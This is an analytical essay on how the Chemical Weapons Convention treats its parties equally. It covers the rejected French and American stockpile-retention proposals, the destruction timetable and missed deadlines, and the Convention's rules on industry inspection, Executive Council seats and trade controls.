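# Equal obligations in arms control: the Chemical Weapons Convention, the nuclear test ban and a universal AI prohibition

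## Requiring every holder to destroy its chemical weapons

The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) bans chemical weapons and requires every state that has them to destroy them. Governments negotiated it in Geneva at the Conference on Disarmament, which then had 39 member states, and opened it for signature on 13 January 1993. It entered into force on 29 April 1997, and the Arms Control Association's *The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) at a Glance* (2024) lists 193 parties. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) lets five states keep nuclear weapons in return for a promise to negotiate on disarmament. The CWC makes no such exception, though its negotiators came closer to making one than the final text suggests.

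### Article I and the bar on reservations

Article I sets out the basic obligations in five paragraphs, all beginning with "Each State Party". The full wording appears in the Conference on Disarmament's *Draft Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, Stockpiling and Use* (1992), which the chairman of the talks issued that August.

Paragraph 1 lists what a party may never do "under any circumstances". Under clause (a), it may not develop, produce, acquire, stockpile or retain chemical weapons, or transfer them to anyone, directly or indirectly. Clause (b) bans use. Clause (c) bans military preparations for use, so an army may not train its gunners to fire gas shells even if it owns none. Under clause (d), a party may not assist, encourage or induce anyone to do what the Convention forbids a party to do.

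Most of the later argument was about two parts of that wording. The verb "retain" rules out keeping a stock of any size. The phrase "never under any circumstances" rules out gas attacks even on an enemy who has used gas first, which the older law did not always forbid. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of poison gas in war but not its possession, and states could join it with reservations, which are declarations that change what a treaty requires of the state making them. *The Projected Chemical Weapons Convention* (Bernauer 1990), a guide to the talks written for the UN's disarmament research institute, describes Iraq's reservation. Iraq did not regard itself as bound toward an enemy whose forces, or whose allies' forces, disregarded the Protocol. It used mustard gas and nerve agents in its war with Iran in the 1980s, and sometimes justified this by alleging that Iran had used chemical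 weapons first.

Paragraph 2 of Article I requires each party to destroy the chemical weapons it owns or possesses, and any others in places under its jurisdiction or control. Paragraph 3 extends this duty to weapons it abandoned on another party's territory, and paragraph 4 extends it to its production plants. Paragraph 5 prohibits parties from using riot control agents, such as tear gas, as a method of warfare.

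Paragraph 2 applies in the same words to a state with no chemical weapons and a state with 40,000 tonnes of agent. The first only has to declare that it has none, while the second faces decades of industrial work. The duty depends on the weapons, wherever they turn up, rather than on a list of countries. A party that discovers a forgotten store after its first declaration must report it, secure it and destroy it like any other party.

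Some neutral wording favors states with a particular history. Under Articles III and IV of the *Chemical Weapons Convention* (1993), a party may exclude from declaration and destruction any weapons that it buried on its own territory before 1977 or dumped at sea before 1985. Separate rules cover weapons made before 1925, and those made from 1925 to 1946 that have decayed past use. Any state may rely on these dates, but only states that had chemical weapons decades ago have a reason to. Drafters checking a treaty for hidden distinctions between states should therefore look at its cut-off dates as well as the terms it uses for states.

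Article XXII, in the official text of the OPCW's *Chemical Weapons Convention*, prevents states from exempting themselves from these obligations when they join. (The OPCW, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, is the body in The Hague that carries out the treaty.) States may not attach reservations to the articles, and may attach them to the annexes only if they are compatible with the treaty's object and purpose. The looser rule for the annexes matters less than it may seem, because the duty to destroy and its final deadline are in the articles, and because the annexes have the same legal force as the articles, as the U.S. government's *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production* notes. Reservations can make an equal ban unequal, as they had with the Geneva Protocol.

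### Proposals to keep some weapons

Chemical weapons had been on the agenda of the Geneva talks since August 1968, according to the Federation of American Scientists' chronology, and had their own working group from March 1980. In a 1983 paper, the United States already proposed that every party eliminate its existing stockpiles. The delegates' shared draft, called the "rolling text", required all production to end as soon as the treaty entered into force. But destruction would take about ten years, during which some parties would lawfully have chemical weapons while others had none. Each proposal to keep weapons arose from this imbalance.

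France moved first, when its foreign minister, Jean-Bernard Raimond, told the Conference in February 1987 that France did not rule out acquiring a limited chemical deterrent. On 11 June the French delegation submitted its plan, *Working paper on the maintenance of security balance among all the parties* (1987). As Bernauer describes it, any party could have held a "security stockpile" of roughly 1,000 to 2,000 tonnes of agent through most of the ten-year destruction period. It could have produced these weapons after joining, at a single plant open to international inspectors, and stored them at locations it did not have to reveal. It would have destroyed them in the last two years of the period.

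France wanted the largest stocks reduced first. Peace Magazine's *Preventing Chemical Warfare* reported Ambassador Pierre Morel's argument that because states held unequal stocks, the transition to disarmament could create an imbalance between them. If every state began destroying its weapons at the same time, one with a small stock would soon have none, while the Soviet Union and the United States would still have many. France denied having chemical weapons, but some observers took its proposal as a sign that it had a few or intended to acquire them.

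The French plan would have let every party hold a security stockpile, including those that had never owned chemical weapons. It was nondiscriminatory in the strict sense that its basic rules were the same for every party. A treaty can treat states equally by letting all of them arm. The ceiling was also generous, since no state apart from Russia and the United States later declared as much as 2,000 tonnes. Almost all the other delegations objected, and President François Mitterrand withdrew the plan at the UN General Assembly in September 1988.

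A year later the United States proposed keeping a smaller stockpile, on different terms. President George H.W. Bush made a three-part offer to the General Assembly on 25 September 1989, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Bush Challenges Soviets to Cut Chemical Arms by 80%*. The United States would destroy more than 80 percent of its stockpile immediately, before any treaty, if the Soviet Union made matching cuts. It would destroy 98 percent within eight years of a treaty, if the Soviet Union joined. It would destroy the last 2 percent by the end of the tenth year, but only once every nation able to build chemical weapons had signed.

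Bernauer put that 2 percent at perhaps 500 to 800 tonnes of agent, which is consistent with the later declarations. Two percent of the American total is about 555 tonnes, and 2 percent of the Russian total is 800. This is a small reserve militarily, but it would have created two legal classes of state. Two states could have kept a stock for as long as the condition went unmet, while a state with none on the first day could never have built one.

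Keeping the 2 percent was meant to give other states a reason to join. American officials had told Moscow that they opposed destroying everything before the treaty entered into force because this would weaken that incentive, and the same reasoning applied to keeping a remainder afterward. But the condition let the most reluctant state decide whether the remainder would be destroyed. Bernauer asked at the time how anyone would define a state "capable" of making chemical weapons, and whether the pause belonged in the treaty itself or in a separate protocol, and neither question had a good answer. Egypt and North Korea have still neither signed the CWC nor ratified it, which is the formal step by which a state agrees to be bound. Bernauer's guide cites a list from the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI that includes Egypt among the states known to have held chemical weapons in the past.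 If the treaty had included the American condition, Washington and Moscow could lawfully hold their 2 percent today, 29 years after entry into force.

The Soviet Union welcomed the offer in general but rejected that part of it. It proposed that the two sides stop production, bilaterally make deep cuts in their stockpiles or destroy them entirely, and renounce use in all circumstances. The Americans refused to stop production. According to press reports that Bernauer collected, the administration had decided in September 1989 to seek a right to continue producing after the treaty entered into force. It wanted to build a new generation of "binary" weapons, which keep two less toxic chemicals apart until the munition is in flight. But final assembly of the artillery shell was behind schedule, and the Bigeye bomb had technical faults. Under an early treaty, the United States would have had to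 give up its old weapons before the new ones were ready. At the Malta summit in December 1989, Bush reportedly offered to drop the demand if the Soviets accepted the September plan. The two governments signed a bilateral agreement on deep cuts in June 1990, but it never entered into force.

The United States made both demands because it wanted to be able to answer a chemical attack in kind. Supporters of the binary program argued that without chemical weapons to respond with, the United States might have to resort to nuclear weapons sooner. The Heritage Foundation's *Four Principles for Curtailing The Proliferation of Biological and Chemical Arms* listed the threat of retaliation as its first principle. Retaliating in kind requires chemical weapons, so the argument for retaliation was also an argument for keeping stocks.

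At the Conference on Disarmament on 14 February 1991, during the Gulf War, states without chemical weapons objected to letting some parties keep theirs (*Final Record of the Five Hundred and Eighty-Second Plenary Meeting*, 1991). Iran's foreign minister, Ali Akbar Velayati, wanted the draft freed of "any discriminatory provisions" and said that keeping stocks, "whatever the pretext", would give the impression that such weapons were militarily useful. The Indonesian ambassador, Loeis, said that states that neither had nor wanted chemical weapons should not find, when the destruction period ended, that certain parties could keep theirs. Indonesia would have difficulty supporting such a treaty, Loeis said, and protesting at that point would be too politically damaging for a country like Indonesia.

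Three months later the United States conceded every point. In a statement of 13 May 1991 (George H.W. Bush Presidential Library, 1991), Bush gave up the use of chemical weapons "for any reason, including retaliation", from the day the convention entered into force. He committed the United States unconditionally to destroying all its stocks within ten years of that day, and said it would propose that all other states do the same. The GAO, Congress's auditing office, also recorded the change. The convention's final text follows the May statement on both use and destruction.

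### Whether the charge of discrimination ended them

The evidence only partly supports the view that the great powers agreed to destroy their chemical weapons because states without them complained of unequal treatment.

Unequal treatment explains the French plan's failure least well. According to Bernauer, other delegations objected that the plan would encourage the spread of chemical weapons, undermine the purpose of the treaty, sour the talks and complicate verification. Unequal treatment is not among these objections, and it would have been hard to raise because the plan gave every state the same right. If any country was arguing from fairness in 1987, it was France, on behalf of small holders against large ones. The plan failed because it could have led to new chemical arsenals in countries that had none.

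For the American plan, at least, the charge of discrimination is documented. Bernauer reports that well before 1991, developing countries were calling Western export controls on chemicals discriminatory because some countries kept chemical weapons while others could not get them. He compared the complaint to the one that had plagued the NPT since 1968. The February speeches then applied it to the retention of stocks, and the reversal followed within a hundred days. The speeches' argument had some force, because Indonesia's participation mattered more to a worldwide ban than keeping 555 tonnes of aging nerve and mustard agent.

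But the sequence proves little, because the Gulf War came between the two positions. Bush's statement opens with that war and the threat of gas in the hands of "unscrupulous regimes", and does not mention discrimination. A politician's public reasons may not be the real ones, so a private source counts for more here. *Confidential Conference Notes* (1991), from a meeting at Rougemont on 1 to 4 May that year, records remarks by Matthew Meselson, the Harvard biologist and campaigner against chemical weapons. Meselson reported that the Kuwait crisis had raised chemical weapons to the highest level of political attention, and that Washington had made a high-level decision not to affirm retaliation in kind. He thought that a decision not to answer Iraqi gas with American gas most probably lay behind this.

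This account is second-hand, and part of it is Meselson's inference. But it dates from before the announcement, so it was not shaped by hindsight, and it offers a motive that does not depend on pressure from Iran or Indonesia. The United States had apparently decided not to retaliate with chemical weapons even against an enemy that had used gas on a large scale only three years earlier, and if so, it no longer had a use for the reserve.

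The Czechoslovak delegate also told the February meeting that events in the Gulf were pushing the Conference toward an early conclusion. According to an account posted on The Trench (2018), a website on chemical and biological disarmament, better relations between Washington and Moscow had allowed the two to settle their own dispute over chemical weapons, which weakened the drive for a global ban until the war restored it.

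When the United States dropped the 2 percent condition in its May statement, it also proposed that parties refuse to trade in weapons-related chemicals with states that stayed out. The condition had been a way to put pressure on holdouts, and the trade restriction would do the same without requiring anyone to keep weapons. Washington was still worried that some states might refuse to join, but it had found a way to press them that other governments could accept. The objections of the non-possessors probably did influence that choice.

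It seems that the war removed the military case for keeping part of the stockpile, while the complaint about unequal treatment made keeping it hard to defend. None of these sources records an American official giving that complaint as the reason for the change. In his introduction to Thakur and Haru (2006), *The Chemical Weapons Convention*, Ramesh Thakur credits equality and non-discrimination with encouraging wide adherence from the start, and contrasts the CWC with the "chemical apartheid" that a treaty on the NPT's pattern would have created. His claim concerns the effect of equal terms once the treaty existed, and does not explain why the strongest holder accepted them. The case therefore does not show drafters that moral pressure alone can move such a state.

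### The destruction schedule

The treaty allows no state to keep chemical weapons permanently, but it still needed a rule for the years in which holders were destroying theirs. That rule, in Part IV(A) of the Verification Annex, sorts chemical weapons into three categories. Category 1 covers weapons based on the chemicals in Schedule 1, the treaty's list of the most dangerous agents, such as sarin and VX. Category 2 covers weapons based on any other toxic chemical, such as phosgene. Category 3 covers unfilled munitions and equipment. Holders had to destroy everything in Categories 2 and 3 in equal yearly portions within five years of the treaty's entry into force.

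The deadlines for destroying Category 1 weapons are cumulative: at least 1 percent within three years, 20 percent within five, 45 percent within seven and everything within ten. An original party that declared 10,000 tonnes therefore had to destroy at least 100 tonnes by the first deadline, 2,000 by the second, 4,500 by the third and all 10,000 by the fourth.

| Years after entry into force | Date | Share destroyed | Tonnes destroyed | Tonnes left |
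|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 29 April 2000 | 1% | 100 | 9,900 |
| 5 | 29 April 2002 | 20% | 2,000 | 8,000 |
| 7 | 29 April 2004 | 45% | 4,500 | 5,500 |
| 10 | 29 April 2007 | 100% | 10,000 | 0 |

Most of the destruction comes late in the schedule. The first step requires little more than showing that this state's first plant works. The state then has to destroy 950 tonnes a year in the fourth and fifth years, 1,250 in the sixth and seventh, and more than 1,800 in the last three. This schedule suited states that had yet to build plants, but it left the largest volume for the final years, when earlier delays would be hardest to make up.

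The annex bases the order of destruction on a principle of "levelling out" and on the parties' interest in undiminished security. France raised this concern in 1987, and the schedule only partly meets it. Since the percentages are the same for every holder, a state with 40,000 tonnes and a state with 1,000 still have 22,000 and 550 after seven years. The gap between them has shrunk by almost half, but the larger stock is still forty times the smaller. Equal percentages are easy to write and check, but they do not make states equally secure during the destruction period, and a state with no chemical weapons remains exposed to both stocks until destruction is complete.

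A holder that falls behind can ask for more time. It must apply to the Executive Council, the OPCW's smaller governing body, at least 180 days before an intermediate deadline. To extend the ten-year deadline, it must apply by the end of the ninth year with reasons and a detailed plan. The Conference of the States Parties, in which every member sits, decides on the request after the Council makes a recommendation. An extension must be the minimum necessary and may "in no case" run beyond 15 years after entry into force, which made 29 April 2012 the last possible date. A state granted an extension must report on its progress every 90 days.

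The deadline for finishing destruction runs from the treaty's entry into force, so a state that joins late gets no extra time. A state that joins after the tenth year must destroy its weapons as soon as possible, in an order that the Executive Council sets.

### Who pays and who watches

Article IV requires each party to pay for destroying its own chemical weapons and, unless the Executive Council decides otherwise, for the international inspectors who verify their storage and destruction. The negotiators could have divided inspection costs among all parties on the UN scale of contributions, as the treaty does for the extra checks when two states already inspect each other under their own agreement. Because the holder pays, states that never had chemical weapons do not have to subsidize the disarmament of those that did. The rule also placed a heavy financial burden on Russia in the 1990s.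 The parties undertake to cooperate with others that ask for help with destruction methods, and in practice the United States and other governments paid for a good part of the Russian program and for the Albanian one.

The treaty's rules deliberately make destruction slow and expensive. Destruction must be essentially irreversible, and a state may not dump weapons in any body of water, bury them or burn them in open pits, which were the cheap methods of earlier decades.

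OPCW inspectors monitor the weapons from declaration to destruction. Within 30 days of the treaty taking effect for it, the holder must declare the precise location, quantity and type of its weapons, including site diagrams and the nominal fill of each kind of shell. Inspectors then count the stock, and may seal and tag it. After that, the holder may move the weapons only to a destruction plant. It may do routine maintenance under inspection, but may not replace the agent or the munition bodies, so it cannot renew the stock as it ages.

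The Conference on Disarmament's August 1992 draft also has inspectors follow the work closely. They get unimpeded access to all parts of a storage site and give 48 hours' notice of a visit. The holder tells them at least four hours before each shipment leaves a store for a destruction plant. Inspectors are also physically present at the plant, alongside monitoring instruments. None of this applies to a state that declared nothing, so possessor states, those that held chemical weapons when they joined, faced a far more intrusive regime than other members. Nobody seems to have called this inequality discriminatory. Inspection of the civilian chemical industry, which affects many more countries, is a separate system.

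### The record

Eight states eventually declared stocks that they had to destroy. The table uses Arms Control Association data, except for the US completion date, because the United States finished after the association compiled its US figures.

| State | Declared Category 1 weapons (tonnes) | Destruction completed |
|---|---|---|
| Russia | 40,000 | 27 September 2017 |
| United States | 27,771 | 7 July 2023 |
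| Syria | 1,308 | Declared stock gone; undeclared chemicals remain |
| India | 1,044 | 16 March 2009 |
| South Korea | 605 | 10 July 2008 |
| Libya | 26.3 | 4 May 2013 |
| Albania | 16 | 11 July 2007 |
| Iraq | Unknown | Announced 13 March 2018 |

The known quantities total about 70,770 tonnes, of which Russia and the United States held 96 percent. The OPCW's total for all declared agent, including Category 2, is 72,304 tonnes. These figures cover only what states declared, and the Syrian row shows how much a declaration can leave out.

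Almost none of the states with chemical weapons met the original timetable. Russia destroyed the first 1 percent of its stockpile, 400 tonnes, in April 2003, three years late. In December 2006, four months before the ten-year deadline, the OPCW granted extensions of different lengths to every possessor except Albania, which was close to finishing but then missed the deadline by ten weeks. South Korea and India finished within their extended deadlines.

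Russia and the United States both received the longest extension that the treaty allows, to 29 April 2012. The United States requested this extension even though it had told the OPCW earlier in 2006 that it did not expect to finish by then. Bernauer notes that in 1988 the Defense Department had optimistically expected to complete the work by 1997 for $2.7 billion.

By late 2011 it was clear that Russia, the United States and Libya would miss the final deadline, and the CWC had no procedure for that. In December the Conference of the States Parties decided that the three should continue destroying their weapons in the shortest time possible, name a planned completion date, report regularly on progress and receive visits from Executive Council members. It could instead have treated a missed deadline as a breach and turned to the treaty's penalties, which range from suspending a state's rights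 under the CWC to recommending collective measures or taking the case to the UN Security Council. States in the OPCW usually settle such matters by consensus, but this decision went to a vote and passed 101 to 1. Iran, which held that the United States was in breach, voted against.

When the deadline passed, the United States had destroyed about 90 percent of its stock, Russia about 62 percent and Libya a little over half. About 18,000 tonnes remained, almost all of it held by the two largest military powers. Libya finished destroying its Category 1 chemicals in May 2013, and Russia finished in September 2017. By then the parties together had destroyed 96 percent of all declared weapons, as Sanders-Zakre (2018) reported in *CWC Parties Discuss Chemical Threats*, and nearly all of the rest were American. VOA's *Progress and Setbacks in Ridding the World of Chemical Weapons* later gave the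 US figure as 98 percent, with the remainder due to be destroyed in 2023. Workers at the Blue Grass depot in Kentucky destroyed the last American munition, a rocket filled with sarin, on 7 July 2023.

### Whether tolerance made a tier in practice

A critic may object that these dates show the treaty did not treat states equally in practice. It gave every holder ten years to destroy its weapons, or fifteen at most. Russia took more than twenty and the United States more than twenty-six, yet neither lost its vote or was penalized. For eleven years after the last permissible date, at least one permanent member of the Security Council had weapons that the treaty denied to everybody. On this view, some states had chemical weapons while others could not, and the parties voted 101 to 1 to accept this. The critic may add that the United States in effect kept the 2 percent that Bush gave up in 1991,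 and at first kept much more, since it still had 10 percent in April 2012.

The reply is that a treaty has tiers only if its text gives some parties a lasting right that others lack, and the United States and Russia had no lasting right to keep chemical weapons. Under the NPT, a nuclear-weapon state may keep its weapons, improve them and build its forces around them, with no end date. After April 2012, the United States and Russia had no right to keep any chemical weapons. They could not make new weapons or replace the fill of old ones, and Article I barred them from using those that remained. The remaining stocks were under inspection at the holder's expense and could be removed only for destruction. Neither state ever claimed that missing the deadline entitled it to keep weapons, and both eventually destroyed all that they had declared. A state that meant to preserve an advantage would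 not have destroyed nine-tenths of its stock before the deadline.

The delays also have more mundane explanations than privilege. Bernauer pointed out in 1989 that the Soviet Union had no destruction plant, and doubted that either it or the United States could destroy even 80 percent of its chemical weapons before the mid-1990s. Russia then had to build its plants during an economic collapse. In the United States, communities near the depots fought the incinerators, and Congress made the army develop other methods for two of the sites. The treaty also requires parties to give the highest priority to safety and the environment while they destroy weapons. A schedule of equal percentages was bound to be hardest to meet for the two states with 96 percent of the tonnage.

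The parties were also patient with weaker states, up to a point. The 2011 decision covered Libya on the same terms as the two great powers, and Albania missed its deadline without penalty. But Libya had only 26 tonnes to destroy and was in a civil war, and Albania was only ten weeks late. No minor power has ever told the OPCW that it would need another decade, so it is unclear whether the parties would accept such a long delay. Syria, which joined in 2013 under threat of American air strikes, had to eliminate its declared stock in well under a year. A critic would point to this contrast, though the law did not require it, since the Council sets the timetable for any state that joins so late.

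The objection is therefore wrong about the treaty's terms but partly right about how the parties behaved. The drafting is partly to blame. The negotiators wrote "in no case" beside a deadline they had reason to doubt, and didn't say what would happen if a party missed it. When the deadline passed, the members had to either declare the two largest holders, the United States and Russia, in breach or improvise. A later deadline for every party would have kept the obligations equal. So would a clause setting out in advance what any late party must do and what it loses until it complies, and that clause would also have spared the members a vote on whether to excuse the two countries.

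## Dividing inspections, votes and trade under the chemical weapons ban

Only eight states had stockpiles to destroy, but the rest of the Convention applies to all 193 parties. They open chemical plants to inspectors, elect the body that supervises the treaty and trade chemicals under its rules. Article I binds them all equally, but some carry heavier burdens or have more influence than others. Most of these differences result from the size of a state's chemical industry, and a few from the state's power.

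### Who gets inspected

The Chemical Weapons Convention cannot ban toxic chemicals outright, because industry depends on them. Phosgene was a weapon in the First World War and is now a raw material for plastics. Article VI therefore gives every party the right to make and use toxic chemicals for peaceful purposes, and requires it to open the relevant plants to inspection. How often inspectors come depends largely on what a plant makes.

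An annex sorts the chemicals of most concern into three lists, called schedules. Schedule 1 chemicals, such as sarin, have little or no peaceful use, and a party may have at most one tonne of them in total, for research, medicine or protection against attack. Schedule 2 chemicals could go into weapons but also have some commercial uses. Thiodiglycol, for example, is an ingredient of both mustard gas and ink. Schedule 3 covers chemicals that industry makes in bulk, such as phosgene. Another category, "other chemical production facilities", covers plants that make unlisted organic chemicals but might be able to make weapons ingredients. A plant becomes open to inspection above 10 tonnes a year for most Schedule 2 chemicals and above 200 tonnes a year for Schedule 3 and unlisted chemicals.

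These thresholds apply equally to the United States, China and Belgium, whereas the NPT requires only the states without nuclear weapons to accept safeguards. The table uses figures from the OPCW's annual report for 2024 (OPCW, 2025).

| Type of plant | Plants open to inspection | States that have them | Inspected in 2024 | Share inspected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | 28 | 24 | 11 | 39% |
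| Schedule 2 | 229 | 24 | 42 | 18% |
| Schedule 3 | 374 | 31 | 10 | 3% |
| Other facilities | 4,441 | 80 | 137 | 3% |
| Total | 5,072 | 80 | 200 | 4% |

Of the 193 parties, 80 had facilities to inspect. Facilities with more dangerous chemicals were much more likely to be inspected, and each inspection took more inspector-days, about 21 at a Schedule 1 site compared with eight at an "other" facility. The "other" facilities still received two-thirds of the visits because there are so many of them. The OPCW pays for these inspections from its regular budget, to which members contribute on the UN scale, so a state with a large industry does not pay for its own inspections, whereas a possessor state did.

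The regional figures are less even. In the 2022 plan for "other" facilities, Asian states had 59 percent of the plants and were due 51 percent of the inspections, according to the OPCW's *Report on the Performance of the Revised Methodology* (2023). Eastern Europe had 4 percent of the plants and 8 percent of the inspections, and Latin America and the Caribbean had 5 percent of the plants and 8 percent of the inspections. The two shares were about equal for the Western group (31 percent of plants, 32 percent of inspections) and Africa (1 percent of each). An Eastern European plant was therefore roughly twice as likely to be inspected as an Asian one.

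A ceiling in the treaty explains at least part of this gap. In any year, a state's combined inspections at Schedule 3 plants and "other" facilities may not exceed three plus 5 percent of the plants it has declared in those categories, or 20, whichever is lower. A state with 20 plants can receive four inspections, or one for every five plants. With 100 plants the limit is eight. From 340 plants upward it stays at 20, so a state with 1,000 plants can have at most 2 percent of them inspected. The same rule applies to every state but benefits those with the largest industries most. When the random draw picks more plants in a state than the ceiling allows, the OPCW moves the surplus inspections to other states.

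The OPCW has also had to decide what equal treatment means when it selects plants for inspection at random. According to an OPCW presentation, when these inspections began in 2000, staff first drew a state, with every state equally likely, and then drew a plant within it. If a country had only one plant, that plant was as likely to be chosen as all of a major producer's plants combined. A later method drew plants directly and took into account how many each state had. Drawing by state treats governments equally, but treating companies equally requires drawing by plant, so no method can do both.

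The current method is a compromise that favors the more relevant plants but also aims to reach at least half of the states with inspectable plants, and preferably 60 percent. In 2022, the more relevant plants made up 22 percent of the pool and were due 40 percent of the inspections, and the plan covered 42 of 79 states, or 53 percent. This balance will get harder to keep because about three-quarters of those states had almost no uninspected plants left, while four or five would still have many. The OPCW will have to either reinspect the same plants in small countries or concentrate on a few large countries, and some members have already complained about repeat visits.

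### Why nobody has used the challenge inspection

Routine inspectors visit only what a state has declared. Any party may also request a challenge inspection at any location in another party's territory, declared or not, and the other party may not refuse. Only the Executive Council can stop the inspection, by a vote of three-quarters of all its members (31 of 41) within 12 hours. On paper, this is the most equal provision in the treaty. Dorn and Scott (1995) pointed out in *The Compliance Provisions in the Chemical Weapons Convention* that Iraq, once it was a party, could request an inspection of the Pentagon.

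That possibility worried the United States, which had itself proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere" in the 1980s and then backed away. The result was "managed access", under which inspectors negotiate with the host over what they see inside the site. The host may cover equipment and put away papers, but it must let the inspectors past the perimeter within 108 hours of their arrival in the country. It may also take into account its constitutional obligations on searches and property. Any state may rely on that clause, but it suits the United States, whose constitution limits searches.

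The OPCW reported in a 2025 background paper, the *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, Stockpiling and Use*, that no party had ever requested a challenge inspection. Governments rarely explain why they have not made a request, so the reasons are mostly inferred. A government requesting an inspection must name a place and describe its concern, which may expose its intelligence sources. If the inspectors find nothing, the accused state can say it was cleared, even if it used the four and a half days to clean up. It may also retaliate with a request of its own.

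Parties also have easier ways to raise a suspicion, such as asking another party for clarification, which requires no visit. In Syria, where the suspicions were strongest, the OPCW set up special teams to check the government's declaration and investigate attacks, so no single government had to demand an inspection. According to the OPCW, by the end of 2024 the declaration team had raised 26 issues and resolved only seven, and Syria had amended its declaration 20 times. The teams uncovered a good deal, including an undeclared production plant, but they had no right to go anywhere at short notice.

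Without challenge inspections, the burden of verification falls on states that declare their plants honestly. Inspectors visit a hidden site only if another party is willing to accuse the state of running a secret program. Every party has an equal right to make that accusation, but few governments gather enough intelligence to use it well.

### Seats on the Executive Council

The Conference of the States Parties elects the Executive Council's 41 members for two-year terms. The OPCW's *Executive Council* page lists the considerations behind its membership as fair geographical distribution, the importance of the chemical industry, and political and security interests. It adds that every member state has the right to serve in rotation. Article VIII turns these considerations into a quota of seats for each region, some of which go "as a rule" to the states in that region with the most significant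 chemical industries.

| Regional group | Seats | Industry seats among them |
|---|---|---|
| Africa | 9 | 3 |
| Asia | 9 | 4 |
| Eastern Europe | 5 | 1 |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 7 | 3 |
| Western Europe and others | 10 | 5 |
| Asia or Latin America and the Caribbean, in turn | 1 | – |
| Total | 41 | 16 |

The quotas are not proportional to the number of countries in each group. About 30 states in the Western group, which includes the United States, Canada and Australia, share ten seats, while more than 50 African states share nine. Defenders of the quotas usually argue that the countries with the most plants receive most of the inspections and pay much of the budget, so they should have a consistent say in how the OPCW runs inspections. That is a reasonable argument for reserving some seats, but not for any particular number.

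Dorn and Scott called the industry seats "quasi-permanent", but unlike permanent seats on the UN Security Council, the Convention does not assign them to named states. A country qualifies through published industrial data, which can change, and its regional group may also weigh other factors. The seats also carry no veto. Each member of the Executive Council has one vote, and decisions of substance need two-thirds of all members, or 28 votes, so it takes at least 14 members to block one.

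Russia's recent candidacies show how much less secure an industry seat is than a permanent one. In November 2023, four Eastern European states competed for three places and Russia came last. That left it without a seat for the first time in the OPCW's history, as The Moscow Times' *Russia Fails To Win Seat on Chemical Watchdog Board* (2023) reported. Russia has stood and lost every year since. Online.ua's *Russia was not re-elected to the OPCW Executive Council* gave the 2023 vote count, and 112.ua's *Russia has once again failed to secure a seat* gave the 2024 count. The 2025 figures come from TASS's *Russia unable to regain OPCW Executive Council seat* and, for Ukraine's votes, Krychkovska's *Ukraine elected to Executive Council of Organisation for Prohibition of Chemical Weapons* (2025). The Ukrainian agency UNN reported the latest count in *Россия в четвёртый раз подряд не вошла в Исполнительный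 совет ОЗХО*.

| Election | Winners and their votes | Votes for Russia |
|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | Ukraine 126, Poland 123, Lithuania 76 | 65 |
| November 2024 | Czechia 128, North Macedonia 86 | 56 |
| November 2025 | Slovenia 122, Slovakia 107, Ukraine 99 | 51 |
| November 2026 | Poland 117, Estonia 111 | 46 |

A regional group can avoid a contested election by nominating only as many candidates as it has seats. The Eastern European group could not agree on such a list in 2025, so the whole membership voted, according to *Germany at the 30th Conference of States Parties to the OPCW*, by Germany's Permanent Representation to the OPCW.

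China Daily reported that Russia blamed the first defeat on Western pressure and "financial and economic blackmail". After the fourth, Russia's envoy, Vladimir Tarabrin, complained that states with common military and political interests would now hold more than a third of the Council's seats, according to Sputnik's *俄常驻代表：禁止化学武器组织执行理事会中超三分之一的席位由拥有共同军事利益的国家占据* (2026). A bloc of that size matters because 14 votes can block a decision. Ten Western and five Eastern European seats make 15, so his claim holds if every Western government is counted in the same bloc, although a few belong to no military alliance. But the African and Asian members could also block decisions if they voted together, and the treaty does not prohibit voting as a bloc.

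Russia has a better argument that it did not make in those remarks. By most measures it has the largest chemical industry in its region, and the region's one industry seat should "as a rule" go to such a state. But "as a rule" allows exceptions, and Ukraine argues that a government that uses banned chemicals as weapons cannot supervise the ban. OPCW laboratories found CS, a tear gas, in samples that Ukraine collected at the front in September 2024, but the results did not show who had used it.

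A permanent seat on the Council would have protected Russia from removal, and a veto would have let it block any action over Ukraine. Because CWC members elect the Council, they could remove a state that many of them accuse of breaking the ban. But drafters who choose elections over permanent seats accept the risk that an important state will lose its vote and have less reason to cooperate with the Council. Russia once had more than half of the world's declared chemical weapons.

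In April 2021 the Conference suspended Syria's rights to vote and to hold office over its use of chemical weapons. The Council restored them by consensus on 9 July 2026, after the change of government there, as Abdulghany recounts in *The Restoration of Syria's Institutional Rights*. The suspension was a penalty for conduct and ended when the reasons for it did, so it did not create a class of states with fewer rights.

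### Trade with outsiders and among members

The Convention openly disadvantages states that stay out. Parties may not trade Schedule 1 chemicals with them, and since April 2000 may not trade Schedule 2 chemicals with them either. For Schedule 3 chemicals, an exporter must obtain a certificate from the buyer's government that they are for peaceful use and will not be transferred again. The United States proposed this kind of pressure in 1991, when it stopped insisting on a reserve stockpile. Only Egypt, Israel, North Korea and South Sudan remain outside, and Israel has signed but not ratified.

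This is hard to call discrimination, since any of the four can end it by joining. The restriction is also fairly mild. In 2023 the parties declared transfers of about 9,336 tonnes of Schedule 2 chemicals and 569,311 tonnes of Schedule 3 chemicals, so the Schedule 2 ban covers chemicals that make up less than 2 percent of this trade by weight. Seven parties lawfully exported Schedule 3 chemicals to three of the non-parties that year. The treaty required the Conference to consider further limits on Schedule 3 exports five years after entry into force, but the Conference has never banned them.

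The dispute over trade among the parties is older and more bitter. Article XI promises them the "fullest possible exchange" of chemicals, equipment and technical information for peaceful purposes. It bars them from maintaining restrictions among themselves, even under another international agreement, that are incompatible with their obligations under the Convention and impede trade. They must also review their existing trade rules to make them consistent with the Convention. Many developing countries accepted inspections of their industry expecting easier access to technology in return.

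The Australia Group's export controls conflict with that expectation. The group is an informal arrangement through which more than 40 governments, most of them Western, coordinate these controls. It began in 1985, after Iraq used imported chemicals to make poison gas. Members require licenses for weapons ingredients and for equipment such as corrosion-resistant reactors, and each decides for itself whether to refuse a sale. Iran, Cuba and others in the Non-Aligned Movement have long objected that the controls apply to countries that have joined the CWC and passed its inspections. In their view, a closed group has added a requirement that the treaty does not contain and that the group's own members seldom fail to meet. IDSA's *Preparing For The 4th Review Conference Of The Chemical Weapons Convention* notes that some OPCW members still associate the word "nonproliferation" with a mainly Western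 push for trade controls.

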